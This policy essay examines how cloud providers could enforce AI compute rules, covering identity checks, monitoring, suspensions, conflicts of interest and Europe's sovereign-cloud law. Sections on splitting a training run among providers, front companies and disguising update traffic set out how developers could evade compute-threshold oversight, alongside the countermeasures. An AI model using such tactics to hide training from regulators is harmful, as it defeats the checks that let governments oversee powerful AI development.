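Providers can mostly observe and stop a large training run on rented chips, as the argument requires. They can use billing records to identify the few customers with enough chips, usually recognise undisguised training with classifiers, and switch the machines off. They can't tell what a model is for, or recall a copy that has already left their servers.

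Whether a provider would use these abilities is less certain. It loses revenue from every customer it cuts off, and few businesses would willingly cut off one that pays $15 billion a year. A provider might also fear a lawsuit if it cut off a customer wrongly.

Heim and colleagues say a government would first have to set up formal rules on when a developer may have computing power at a given scale, official channels between providers and the regulator, and a clear division of responsibility between them. They also propose that officials spot-check the providers. A provider that ignored its duties could lose its operating licence or its supply of new chips. The November export rule already uses the second of these threats.

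I expect most large providers would obey a clear order backed by a real penalty. I am less sure a provider would obey if it also answered to another country's courts, as Microsoft did in the Nayara case.

### Which governments can give orders

A state can most easily enforce an order against machines on its own territory. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) maps where those machines are, by recording which Nvidia chips customers could rent in October 2023 in each of the 187 cloud regions, or local groups of data centres, that six large American and Chinese providers ran.

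"Compute North" refers to countries whose clouds have chips suited to developing AI, "Compute South" to countries whose chips are better suited to running finished models, and "Compute Desert" to countries with no public AI cloud.

| Chips available in October 2023 | Where |
|---|---|
| H100, released in 2023 | 8 regions in the United States, 1 in the Netherlands |
| A100, released in 2020 | 48 regions in 17 countries or territories, including 18 in the United States and 9 in China |
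| Only the V100, released in 2017 | 13 countries or territories, including Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa |
| None of these chips | 9 countries that had cloud regions, and every country that had none |

China and the United States together had 49 of the 101 regions with such chips. Most countries had no cloud region from any of the six providers.

Kenya, for instance, was not on the list. Its government could ban a model and punish a local company for using it, but if the model ran in Ireland, Kenya would have to ask the Irish authorities or the provider for help. The European Union hosted 11 of the 101 regions. The Union's threshold of 10^25 operations has force mainly because developers want European customers. If a developer trained a model in Virginia and ignored the Union's rules, European officials could fine it or restrict its sales in Europe, but they would have trouble getting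 the machines in Virginia shut down.

A government may also have power over the company that owns the machines. The US government can put pressure on Amazon wherever Amazon's machines are, so it may have more influence over an American data centre abroad than the host country does. A country with neither the machines nor the company has very little control through providers.

The map is out of date, and it was incomplete even in 2023. Lehdonvirta and colleagues counted regions rather than chips, and left out private clusters and Google's own AI chips. Malaysia had only one region with V100 chips in 2023, but it has since become one of the main importers of advanced American chips, so its government can now give orders that matter if it chooses to.

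A country may not want to supervise its cloud providers, because light supervision can attract data centres, much as low taxes attracted companies to Ireland. Heim and colleagues suggest that the United States and its allies sell advanced chips only to countries that supervise their providers. That could work while they control the supply of the best chips, though it might also push other countries to find different suppliers.

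### Moving the work elsewhere

In 2026, a large customer that lost its provider would have struggled to replace it quickly. Epoch AI reported in May that supply was tight and that the hourly price of an AI chip had risen by about 30% that year. A developer looking for 32,500 chips in one place would have had few sellers to choose from.

It could also look for smaller groups of chips in several places. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two ways to do this. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates machines at several distant sites. In decentralised training, many people contribute machines and nobody is in charge.

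Distributed training already works for the largest models. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* argues that few places can supply enough power for a very large data centre, so companies could run smaller ones on different electricity grids as a single cluster.

Conventional training exchanges information between chips at every step, which is hard to do over long distances. A family of methods called DiLoCo reduces the traffic. It works roughly like this:

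1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on different data for many steps without contacting the others.
3. Each site reports how far its weights have moved.
4. A central program averages these changes and updates the shared model.
5. The sites receive the new weights and continue.

Suppose one weight starts at 0.50, and after a round of training its value at five sites is 0.51, 0.52, 0.53, 0.54 and 0.55. The average change is +0.03, so the shared weight moves to about 0.53. In practice the program also carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds, which improves the result.

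*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest version, in which the central program no longer waits for every site, so a slow or broken one doesn't hold up the rest. In tests on models with up to 9 billion weights, the method matched conventional training. Google also trained a 12-billion-weight model across four US regions over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, according to *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026). That model is small by current standards, and all the sites belonged to Google.

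Dividing a training run among separate groups of chips makes it less efficient. Epoch AI calculates from earlier DiLoCo results that using eight groups has about the same effect as cutting the run's computing by a factor of 1.5. A customer with enough money could make up for this by renting more computing.

Decentralised training is much further behind. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes the largest such run to date, in which anyone could join over ordinary internet connections. It trained a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so the total was:

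6 × (7.2 × 10^10) × (1.1 × 10^12) ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 operations

That is about one-twentieth of the European Union's threshold and one two-hundredth of 10^26 operations. Epoch AI found in December 2025 that decentralised runs were growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for the largest conventional runs. At those rates, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that volunteers and small companies can gather enough chips this decade.

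Distributed computing networks could pass a fixed threshold for training compute. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, was once powerful enough to perform 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, though its machines weren't set up for AI training. If a similar network trained a model, a regulator would have to deal with thousands of participants and would have no single customer to cut off.

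### One run at five providers

Suppose a developer divides a run of 10^26 operations equally among five providers. Each of them sees only 2 × 10^25.

| Number of providers | Operations at each | H100s at each, for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^26 | 32,500 |
| 5 | 2 × 10^25 | 6,500 |
| 11 | 9.1 × 10^24 | 2,960 |
| 20 | 5 × 10^24 | 1,630 |

The developer's legal duties stay the same, because a training threshold applies to the total computing used to train the model. But none of the five providers knows that total. Egan and Heim's scheme for large customers would have warned a provider when a customer reached 50% of the threshold, and here each provider supplies only 20%. Even if splitting the training required 50% more computing, each would supply only 3 × 10^25 operations, or 30% of the threshold.

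Heim and colleagues thought this kind of evasion would be difficult. A new generation of models typically needs about ten times as much computing as the last, so if a government sets its threshold just above the amount used to train existing models, a developer would need more than ten providers to keep each share below it. This argument works for a run of 10^27 operations under a threshold of 10^26, but a developer needs only two providers to hide a run that just reaches the threshold.

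The developer could also use the providers one after another, renting 32,500 chips from the first for 18 days, then the same number from the second, and so on. Each would again see 2 × 10^25 operations. Heim and colleagues suggest checking the rate of computing as well as the total to catch this, since a customer using 32,500 chips is conspicuous even for 18 days, much more so than one using 6,500 chips for 90 days.

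OpenAI and Anthropic both rent from several cloud companies for ordinary commercial reasons, so a provider can't treat a customer as suspicious just because it also buys from a competitor.

Dividing the run also makes it harder to stop. If one of the five providers suspends the account on day 60, the other four can continue at 80% of the original speed and finish on about day 98 instead of day 90. Douillard, Rush and colleagues designed their system to keep training when hardware fails, and a suspended account has much the same effect on it. The developer would have to choose carefully where to run the central program, which combines the sites' results. If a provider shut that program down, the sites would keep training, but their results would not be combined until the developer restarted it elsewhere.

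### What pooling records would take

One remedy is for every provider to tell a regulator about each customer that passes 2 × 10^25 operations. The regulator would then see the same name five times and add up the five shares to get 10^26.

For their totals to be added together, providers would have to measure computing work in the same way. If one assumed that chips run at 40% of full speed and another assumed 100%, their totals for the same work would differ by a factor of 2.5. Providers would also have to use the same period and identify customers by something more reliable than a company name, such as a verified ultimate owner. The computing used by five subsidiaries with different names can be added up correctly only if someone has linked them to their parent company.

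The reporting level must also be low. To catch a run divided among *n* providers, each provider must report customers who reach one *n*th of the threshold. For 20 providers, that is 5 × 10^24 operations, or about 1,630 H100s running for three months. Many more customers would then appear in the reports.

Nearly all companies whose combined computing work across providers reached 10^26 operations would be innocent. A company might reach that total by training five unrelated models at five providers, with no single model coming near the threshold. The total would justify very little more than asking the company what it was doing.

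If the developer used five front companies with no visible connection, the regulator would need technical evidence that the accounts were being used together. Kryś and colleagues suggest looking at how much data a cluster sends and to which network addresses. Each site training a model with a trillion weights produces 500 gigabytes of updates per round if the change to each weight is compressed to 4 bits. Regular transfers of that size between clusters at different providers would be a strong clue. But the developer could send them through intermediate servers and vary the timing. An earlier Prime Intellect run, INTELLECT-1, exchanged updates only about every 38 minutes, and a developer could leave longer gaps.

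Limiting the rate of outgoing data might work better than trying to recognise the pattern. Each site could send its 500 gigabytes in about 13 minutes at 5 gigabits per second, but would need about 11 hours at 100 megabits per second. AI companies already use such limits against theft, and a provider could apply one to any customer with thousands of chips until the customer explained why it needed a higher limit.

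Providers could pool records among themselves with the private matching that Egan and Heim proposed, if competition law allowed it. It would probably be simpler for each provider to report to a government agency, but only providers that the agency can command would take part. If the developer placed two of its five shares of the work in countries that didn't cooperate, the agency would see only 6 × 10^25. If the developer ran part of the work on its own chips, no provider would have a record of that part, as Ansari also points out.

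### Rules on the use of AI

The argument is weaker for rules on what people do with finished models. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, fits in the memory of 13 H100s, so two ordinary AI servers can run it. Smaller models need only one chip. Copies of a model don't have to exchange data, so a customer can put one in Virginia, another in Johor and a third on its own premises.

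Running a chatbot for the public takes far more chips than running one for a criminal group with 20 members, which needs very few. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025 and around a billion users. If half its chips were answering requests, that was roughly one chip for every 1,150 users. At that ratio, a banned chatbot with 50 million users would need over 40,000 chips. The cloud provider could hardly overlook that many, and switching them off would disrupt the service at once.

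The harm also depends on what people ask and what the model answers. A provider that rents out machines can't see either.

A cloud provider that runs a managed model service can see both the customer's data and the computing work. These services are a substantial business. Epoch AI estimates that including the copies of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models that cloud companies run for their own customers would add about 25% to each developer's computing total. A government can require cloud companies to filter requests to these services, keep certain logs and refuse particular users. Someone who downloads an open model and runs it on a rented server avoids these controls.

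Providers that rent out machines can reasonably be expected to enforce rules on their use only in response to outside evidence. After a victim or the police identify a harmful service, the provider finds the account behind it and takes it offline. Kryś and colleagues warn that even this could fail if developers manage to spread inference across a network with no central operator.

### Identity checks with and without observation and control

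A government could require providers only to verify customers' identities and refuse service to those on a list. Or it could also require them to measure how much computing large customers use, investigate unexplained training runs, and stop a run when the regulator orders it.

| Case | Identity checks alone | With observation and control added |
|---|---|---|
| A sanctioned laboratory orders chips under its own name | Refuses it | Refuses it |
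| The same laboratory uses a convincing front company for a large run | Misses it | Notices the run and can stop it, perhaps without learning who is behind it |
| A well-known developer passes 10^26 operations without telling the regulator | Misses it | Catches it from chip-hours, and can stop it if the run isn't finished |
| The same developer divides the run among five providers | Misses it | Misses it unless the providers pool their records |
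| A developer trains in its own data centre | Doesn't apply | Works only with outside inspectors |
| An unlisted customer trains a small specialised model with 10^23 operations | Misses it | Probably misses it |
| Someone uses an open model on one rented server to write malware | Gives the police a name afterwards, if it is genuine | Can also close the account after a complaint |

Checking customers' identities can help enforce rules about who may have computing power, such as sanctions and export controls, but it does very little to enforce rules about which AI models anyone may train.

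Adding observation and control helps most when a large run takes place at one provider. Most of that gain comes from counting chips, which providers already do for billing. A regulator could therefore begin with a fairly simple rule for orders above a few thousand chips. The provider would verify the owner, report the order to a common register, and supply no more chips until the customer has stated the order's purpose. The provider would need a classifier only to check the stated purpose.

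## How control by providers can weaken AI governance

Using cloud providers to govern AI would give a few companies more say over who gets large amounts of computing power, and several of those companies also build AI. They could use that power for their own benefit, or make mistakes that customers can't correct. Governments and thieves might take the records that providers keep, and customers who fear being cut off might leave.

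### Providers that own part of their customers

Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computers to AI developers, hold stakes in some of them, and build competing models. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, ordered all three, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, to supply information about their partnerships. Its staff published their findings a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). By then Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion.

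The investor gets much of this money back in cloud fees. Anthropic had agreed to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud and $3 billion on Google's. One provider noted in an internal document that it was taking little risk because, if its partner ran out of money, the provider could rent the machines to others or use them itself.

A provider that owns part of a customer may hesitate to stop the customer's work because it would lose both rent and some of the value of its shares. Suppose it owns 15% of a developer worth $300 billion. If a suspension reduced the developer's value by 2%, the provider would lose $900 million on its shares alone, compared with a maximum fine of $10 million under SB 1047 for a series of related violations.

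The provider may also be tempted to treat its partner's rivals more strictly. FTC staff wrote that a provider might consider limiting other developers' access to computing power, but didn't report that any had. One provider admitted internally in 2023 that it couldn't serve a growing number of startups, which shows that chips were scarce but not that it was favouring its partner.

The staff had stronger evidence that providers could get confidential information from their partners. At least one provider could see how many customers its partner had, and at least one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. One provider described its partnership as a "crystal ball" that would show what AI companies were going to need.

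These partners had agreed by contract to share information, but a reporting rule could give providers similar information about developers that had not agreed to share it. For example, the start and finish dates in the training reports that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would have given providers a hint of when a competitor was going to release its next model.

FTC staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law, and the report did not necessarily reflect the commissioners' views. Troutman (2025) notes that Commissioner Andrew Ferguson, joined by Melissa Holyoak, partly dissented. The report came out in the last days of the Biden administration, but Squire Patton Boggs' *FTC Report on the Artificial Intelligence Sector Illuminates Future Enforcement* (2025) argues that it and the incoming majority's statements still give an idea of future enforcement.

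The partnerships have since become less exclusive. Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud provider for years, but OpenAI now rents computing power from others too, and Anthropic has agreed to rent from SpaceXAI, a direct competitor. The financial ties remain, and Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after the company's restructuring in October 2025.

A regulator could reduce the conflict of interest by having developers send the sensitive details straight to the government, so that the provider confirms only the number of chips and the dates. The regulator could also require an outside auditor whenever a provider owns part of a customer or competes with it.

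Making it easier to change providers would help too, but it would also weaken enforcement. FTC staff cite signs that OpenAI was still moving its software to Microsoft's cloud 17 months after the two companies announced their partnership. A customer that needs 17 months to move is easy for a provider to exploit, but is also likely to obey a provider that is enforcing the law. The European Union's Data Act is already meant to make switching easier. If it succeeds, customers will have less to fear from an abusive provider, but a justified cut-off will also hurt them less. To make the cut-off effective again, a regulator would have to give the same order to every provider the customer might turn to.

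### Suspended on suspicion

Other countries worry when a government orders providers to cut off customers and nobody knows how officials decide, as Allison and Triolo warned about the 2024 proposal. Customers have the same worry when the provider itself decides.

In the earlier example, a classifier with 95% accuracy would usually flag the one large customer who lied, along with an average of 1.5 honest ones. If the provider suspended everyone the classifier flagged, about three in five of the suspended customers would be honest.

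A badly designed law could encourage providers to suspend innocent customers. Suppose a provider faces a $10 million penalty for keeping a customer who breaks the rules, and no penalty for suspending an innocent one. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that a particular customer is breaking the rules, the expected penalty for keeping that customer is $1 million. A provider that cares only about money will drop the customer if the account is worth less than that, even though the customer is probably innocent. It will keep a $100 million account on the same evidence. Small customers would therefore suffer most of the wrongful suspensions under a rule meant for large ones.

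Suspensions by cloud providers have already caused damage, though not yet under a rule on AI training. When Google suspended Railway, Railway's customers went offline too. Nayara went to court to get its Microsoft services back, but a small company might not have been able to afford the lawyers.

Customers need to know why a provider has suspended them. The provider can't always warn them beforehand, because they might use the time to copy a model elsewhere, but it can give its reasons when it suspends them. The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires hosting companies, including cloud providers, to do this when they suspend an account over illegal content or a breach of their terms. But the Act's rules on appeals apply only to online platforms, which publish users' content, not to firms that just rent out machines.

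An appeal has to be fast to be much use. At $2 per chip-hour, 10,000 chips cost $480,000 a day, so a customer who wins after three months may already have gone out of business. One of the provider's engineers could review the case within a day, and an independent body could hear any further appeal within a week or two. The engineer, the independent body and the customer would all need to see the evidence.

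Liability for mistakes is harder to settle. Standard cloud contracts usually limit what a provider must pay and exclude lost profits. Providers also want the legal protection that banks have. It seems reasonable to protect a provider that makes an honest report, because officials can check the report before anyone acts on it. A suspension does harm at once, so a provider that carelessly suspends a customer should have to pay for at least some of the damage. If a government wrongly ordered the suspension, it would be fairer for the government to pay.

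The main objection to reviewing a case before cutting off a customer is that it takes time. A provider that finds an account attacking a hospital should stop it within minutes and hear the appeal afterwards. But an undeclared training run may last 90 days, and only about 1% of it would happen during a one-day review, so the provider usually has time to ask the customer first.

### Records that others can take

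A provider that checks customers' identities and monitors them collects passport scans, ownership charts and records of what they do. ITIF warned that hackers might target cloud providers to steal the identity documents, and that foreign customers wouldn't want the US government to know how they use the cloud, but it cited no case of either.

Governments, however, have used technology companies' data before. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) describes how the United States did this after the attacks of September 2001. Under a programme called PRISM, it could legally compel technology companies to hand over records about foreigners. Its intelligence agencies also tapped the cables and exchange points that carry internet traffic, and copied data moving between Google's data centres without the company's knowledge. None of this data was collected under AI rules, but the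 history gives foreign customers reason to doubt that officials would use new records only for AI safety.

Some of the new records would be especially valuable to a thief. Under the 2024 proposal, reports on foreign training runs would have included whether the developer had suffered security breaches. Anyone who stole a collection of these reports would learn which developers were training large models and which had been breached before.

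Providers already hold names, payment details and chip-hours for billing, which limits the additional risk. They can reduce it further by keeping less data. A monitor that takes one reading a second from each of 10,000 chips will collect about 78 billion readings in 90 days, but a regulator checking a training-compute threshold needs only the total compute used. The provider could delete the individual readings, but a suspended customer might need them to prove its innocence. One compromise is to delete ordinary readings quickly and keep those that triggered an alarm until the time for an appeal has passed.

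Allison and Triolo propose that AI developers report to their own governments, which would share selected information with one another under agreed criteria. American cloud companies would only confirm that a developer had reported. For example, the French government would receive the details of a French training run, and the US government would receive only what the two governments had agreed to share. This would reassure allies, but including China would be much harder, and a common system would be incomplete without China.

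### Watching a network and cutting someone off

Farrell and Newman mainly examine how governments turn economic networks into weapons. Networks of payments, goods and information tend to grow around a few hubs that nearly everyone uses. A state with legal power over a hub can gather information about everyone who uses it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after a prison designed so that one guard can watch every inmate. The state can also shut an opponent out of the network, which they call the chokepoint effect.

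A state also needs laws and agencies that let it give orders to the companies at the hub. The United States and its allies had these for SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments, and could both watch the payments and cut countries off. On the internet, the United States could collect data, but when Farrell and Newman wrote in 2019, it had no institutions that could make technology companies exclude other countries. It had also chosen to promote an open internet, partly because American companies profited from it.

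In cloud computing, identification and observation make the panopticon effect possible, while the chokepoint effect requires control and the authority to use it. The US government has been building the missing institutions through its 2024 proposal to let officials block certain foreign customers and its November 2026 export rule.

Farrell and Newman predict that the more a state uses this power, the more others will try to leave the network or build a different one. They give the example of China, which began to reconsider its dependence on foreign chips after the United States cut the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE off from its suppliers. But a country will stay in a network as long as it gains more than it loses by staying.

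That last condition makes the prediction hard to disprove, because if nobody leaves, the costs may just not be high enough yet. Farrell and Newman also say they can't predict exactly what other states will do. Europe is a useful test because its governments and companies depend heavily on American clouds but could switch to others at some expense. If they switched because they feared American power, that would support the prediction.

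### Europe's response

In June 2026 the European Commission proposed a law to expand computing capacity in Europe and reduce the EU's dependence on foreign clouds. According to the Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), European providers' share of the European cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stayed there. Three foreign companies have over 70% of the market.

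These figures are evidence against a simple version of the prediction. Europeans learned about PRISM in 2013 but still moved more of their business to American clouds over the following decade. The clouds were convenient and often cheap, and surveillance evidently didn't deter enough customers to stop the shift.

Cut-offs seem to have had more effect, at least on governments. The Dutch government is building its own cloud, and Legal 500's *De overheid bouwt haar eigen cloud* (2026) gives two examples of the risk. US sanctions contributed to the bankruptcy of Amsterdam Trade Bank, and an American company's decision cut off the email of the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor. The Commission also gives the risk of a foreign decision interrupting service as a reason for the new law. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response To US AI Bans* notes that the danger became more obvious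 nine days after the Commission published the proposal, when a leading American AI model was abruptly suspended.

The Act would define four levels of "sovereign" cloud, a service with protection against foreign control. Each public body would choose a level based on how sensitive its work is. The table gives each level's main requirements and the Commission's estimates of how much public-sector use would need it.

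| Level | Main requirement | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data stays in the European Union | 70% |
| 2 | Foreign governments can't read the data or interrupt the service | 20% |
| 3 | European ownership and control, and staff with European citizenship | 9% |
| 4 | Full control of the software supply chain, with no foreign interference | 1% |

The second level is the clearest sign of the reaction that Farrell and Newman predict. To qualify, a foreign-owned provider would have to take measures to avoid exposure to other countries' sanctions and trade controls. An American company would therefore have to arrange its European business so that it could keep serving a customer even if the US government ordered it to stop. If it succeeded, the government would lose a chokepoint. A company that couldn't do this because American law still applied to its parent shouldn't qualify.

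The Act is still a proposal, as European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) confirmed on 18 November. A week earlier, the two members of the European Parliament responsible for it presented draft changes. One of them, Reinier van Lanschot, warned that Europe's critical systems run on foreign technology and "someone else can switch it off", according to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026). Their draft would require private companies in critical sectors to assess whether their most important activities need level 2 or higher, according to techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs*. Mondaq's *European Commission’s Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers For Software* gives late 2027 as the target for adoption.

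Even if the Act passes, many customers may stay with their current providers. Warso and Irion (2026) conclude in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* that the Act is more likely to preserve the status quo. American providers can meet level 1 and might meet level 2. According to Techzine's *EU cloud plans in CADA are ambitious, but spare the US*, they also face no outright ban, and only 15 of the 120 points in a public tender would serve purely to favour European firms.

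Warso and Irion also point out that the assessment leaves out hardware. A Dutch ministry could move from Amazon to a European provider and still depend on Nvidia's chips, which remain subject to American export law.

Leaving a provider is also expensive. ITPro's *EU can't afford sovereign cloud, research claims* reports an estimate that the Act would cost €115 billion over ten years, mostly because organisations would have to rewrite their software. The Commission's highest estimate is €18 billion. The larger estimate may well be too high, since a trade body whose members include Amazon and Google paid for it, but rewriting software for a new cloud does cost money.

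### Money for European machines

Some European spending and computing work is moving to local clouds. According to research by the market research firm Gartner, cited by ITPro, a fifth of European workloads are shifting to local clouds, and spending on sovereign cloud infrastructure will triple between 2025 and 2027. In April 2026 the Commission hired four groups of mostly European providers for its own needs, according to *Cloud*, an article in the German publication Digital Magazin. The Dutch government plans to run its first pilot applications on its new cloud by the end of 2026, start migrating others in 2027, and expand the service across government between 2028 and 2030.

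The largest sums are still targets. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) lists €200 billion for data centres by 2036 and €100 billion for cloud services, AI and "gigafactories", which are very large AI computing centres. The Commission hopes to attract most of this money, and the tender for the gigafactories is still open. Public investment in computers doesn't necessarily produce AI capacity. The European Union had 21% of the machines on a list of the world's most powerful supercomputers, but Lehdonvirta and colleagues note that most scientific supercomputers weren't designed for training AI.

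These plans are partly a response to fear of foreign power, but Europe also lacks data centres, and the Commission wants to support European industry. The US rule on checking foreign cloud customers seems never to have taken effect, so its enforcement probably hasn't driven anyone away. The European evidence therefore supports Farrell and Newman's prediction more strongly for governments' plans than for customers' behaviour, and we can learn little from it about AI rules in particular.

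The effect on AI governance depends on which computing work moves to other providers. A tax office leaving Microsoft doesn't change who can supervise the training of the most powerful models. If large training runs moved to European providers, the US government would lose some control over them, but European regulators would gain some. Coordination would be the bigger difficulty. European providers each have about 2% of the market, so a register of large customers would need reports from many more firms, under many more governments.

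### Mistaking a completed file for control

Suppose 1,000 companies apply to rent large amounts of computing power, and ten of them are fronts for sanctioned laboratories. The identity check catches three. The provider can truthfully tell the regulator that it has verified all 997 of its customers, including seven fronts with convincing papers. If the regulator treats these verifications as proof that the rule is working, it may stop looking for those seven.

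Even an accurate record of a customer's identity can give false assurance, because it doesn't show what the customer is running. ITIF doubts that identity checks would have stopped Volt Typhoon, a hacking group working for the Chinese state. The group used valid accounts and stayed inside some victims' networks for at least five years. Not all of these were cloud accounts, but the case shows that a valid login proves little about the person using it.

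Nobody has yet documented an AI regulator making this mistake, and few regulators have had the chance to make it. The experiment by Findley, Nielson and Sharman showed that anonymous companies can get past the people who should identify them. The claim that officials would then relax their other controls is only a prediction.

Van Lanschot and his co-author fear that the European Commission's version of the cloud law would allow "sovereignty washing", in which a service gets a reassuring label without the protection it implies, and "label shopping", in which a provider seeks approval in the most lenient country. Warso and Irion think the minimum standard could become a ceiling. A cloud provider's identity checks could have similar problems if the law rewarded the provider only for completing them.

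Regulators can guard against false assurance by testing providers as an evader would. Officials could pose as customers with false ownership papers, much as Findley and his colleagues did, and count how many providers accept them. They could also rent 1,000 chips for a day (about $48,000) and run a different workload from the one they declared, to see whether the provider notices. Finally, they could order the provider to stop the job and time how long the provider takes. A provider that does well at checking ownership papers may do badly on the other two tests, so regulators should publish the results separately.

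### Which powers cause which harms

The five problems come from different abilities, and some have much better evidence than others.

| Problem | Where it mainly comes from | Documented so far | Still a prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict of interest | Observation and the power to stop, in the hands of an investor or competitor | Stakes in customers and access to partners' confidential data | Providers sparing a partner or holding back its rivals |
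| Unfair cut-offs | The power to stop | Harm to Railway's customers, who had no contract with Google | Wrongful suspensions under AI rules |
| Loss of confidentiality | Identification and observation | US surveillance through technology companies | Theft of identity files and reports on training runs |
| Flight | The power to stop, and to a lesser extent observation | Government sovereign-cloud projects and proposed laws | A large move of AI training to other providers |
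| False assurance | Identification | Anonymous companies that got past identity checks | Regulators relaxing other controls |

A government that required only identity checks would not increase the power to stop customers, but it would collect sensitive documents and be most likely to overestimate what it had achieved. If it also required observation, it would have a better idea of what customers are doing, but it would also create more records worth stealing.

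Large providers already have the power to cut off customers, and they use it under contracts they mostly write themselves. A law on AI could give them more occasions to use that power, but it could also require them to give reasons, hear appeals and pay for careless mistakes. Some customers would then be better protected than they are now.
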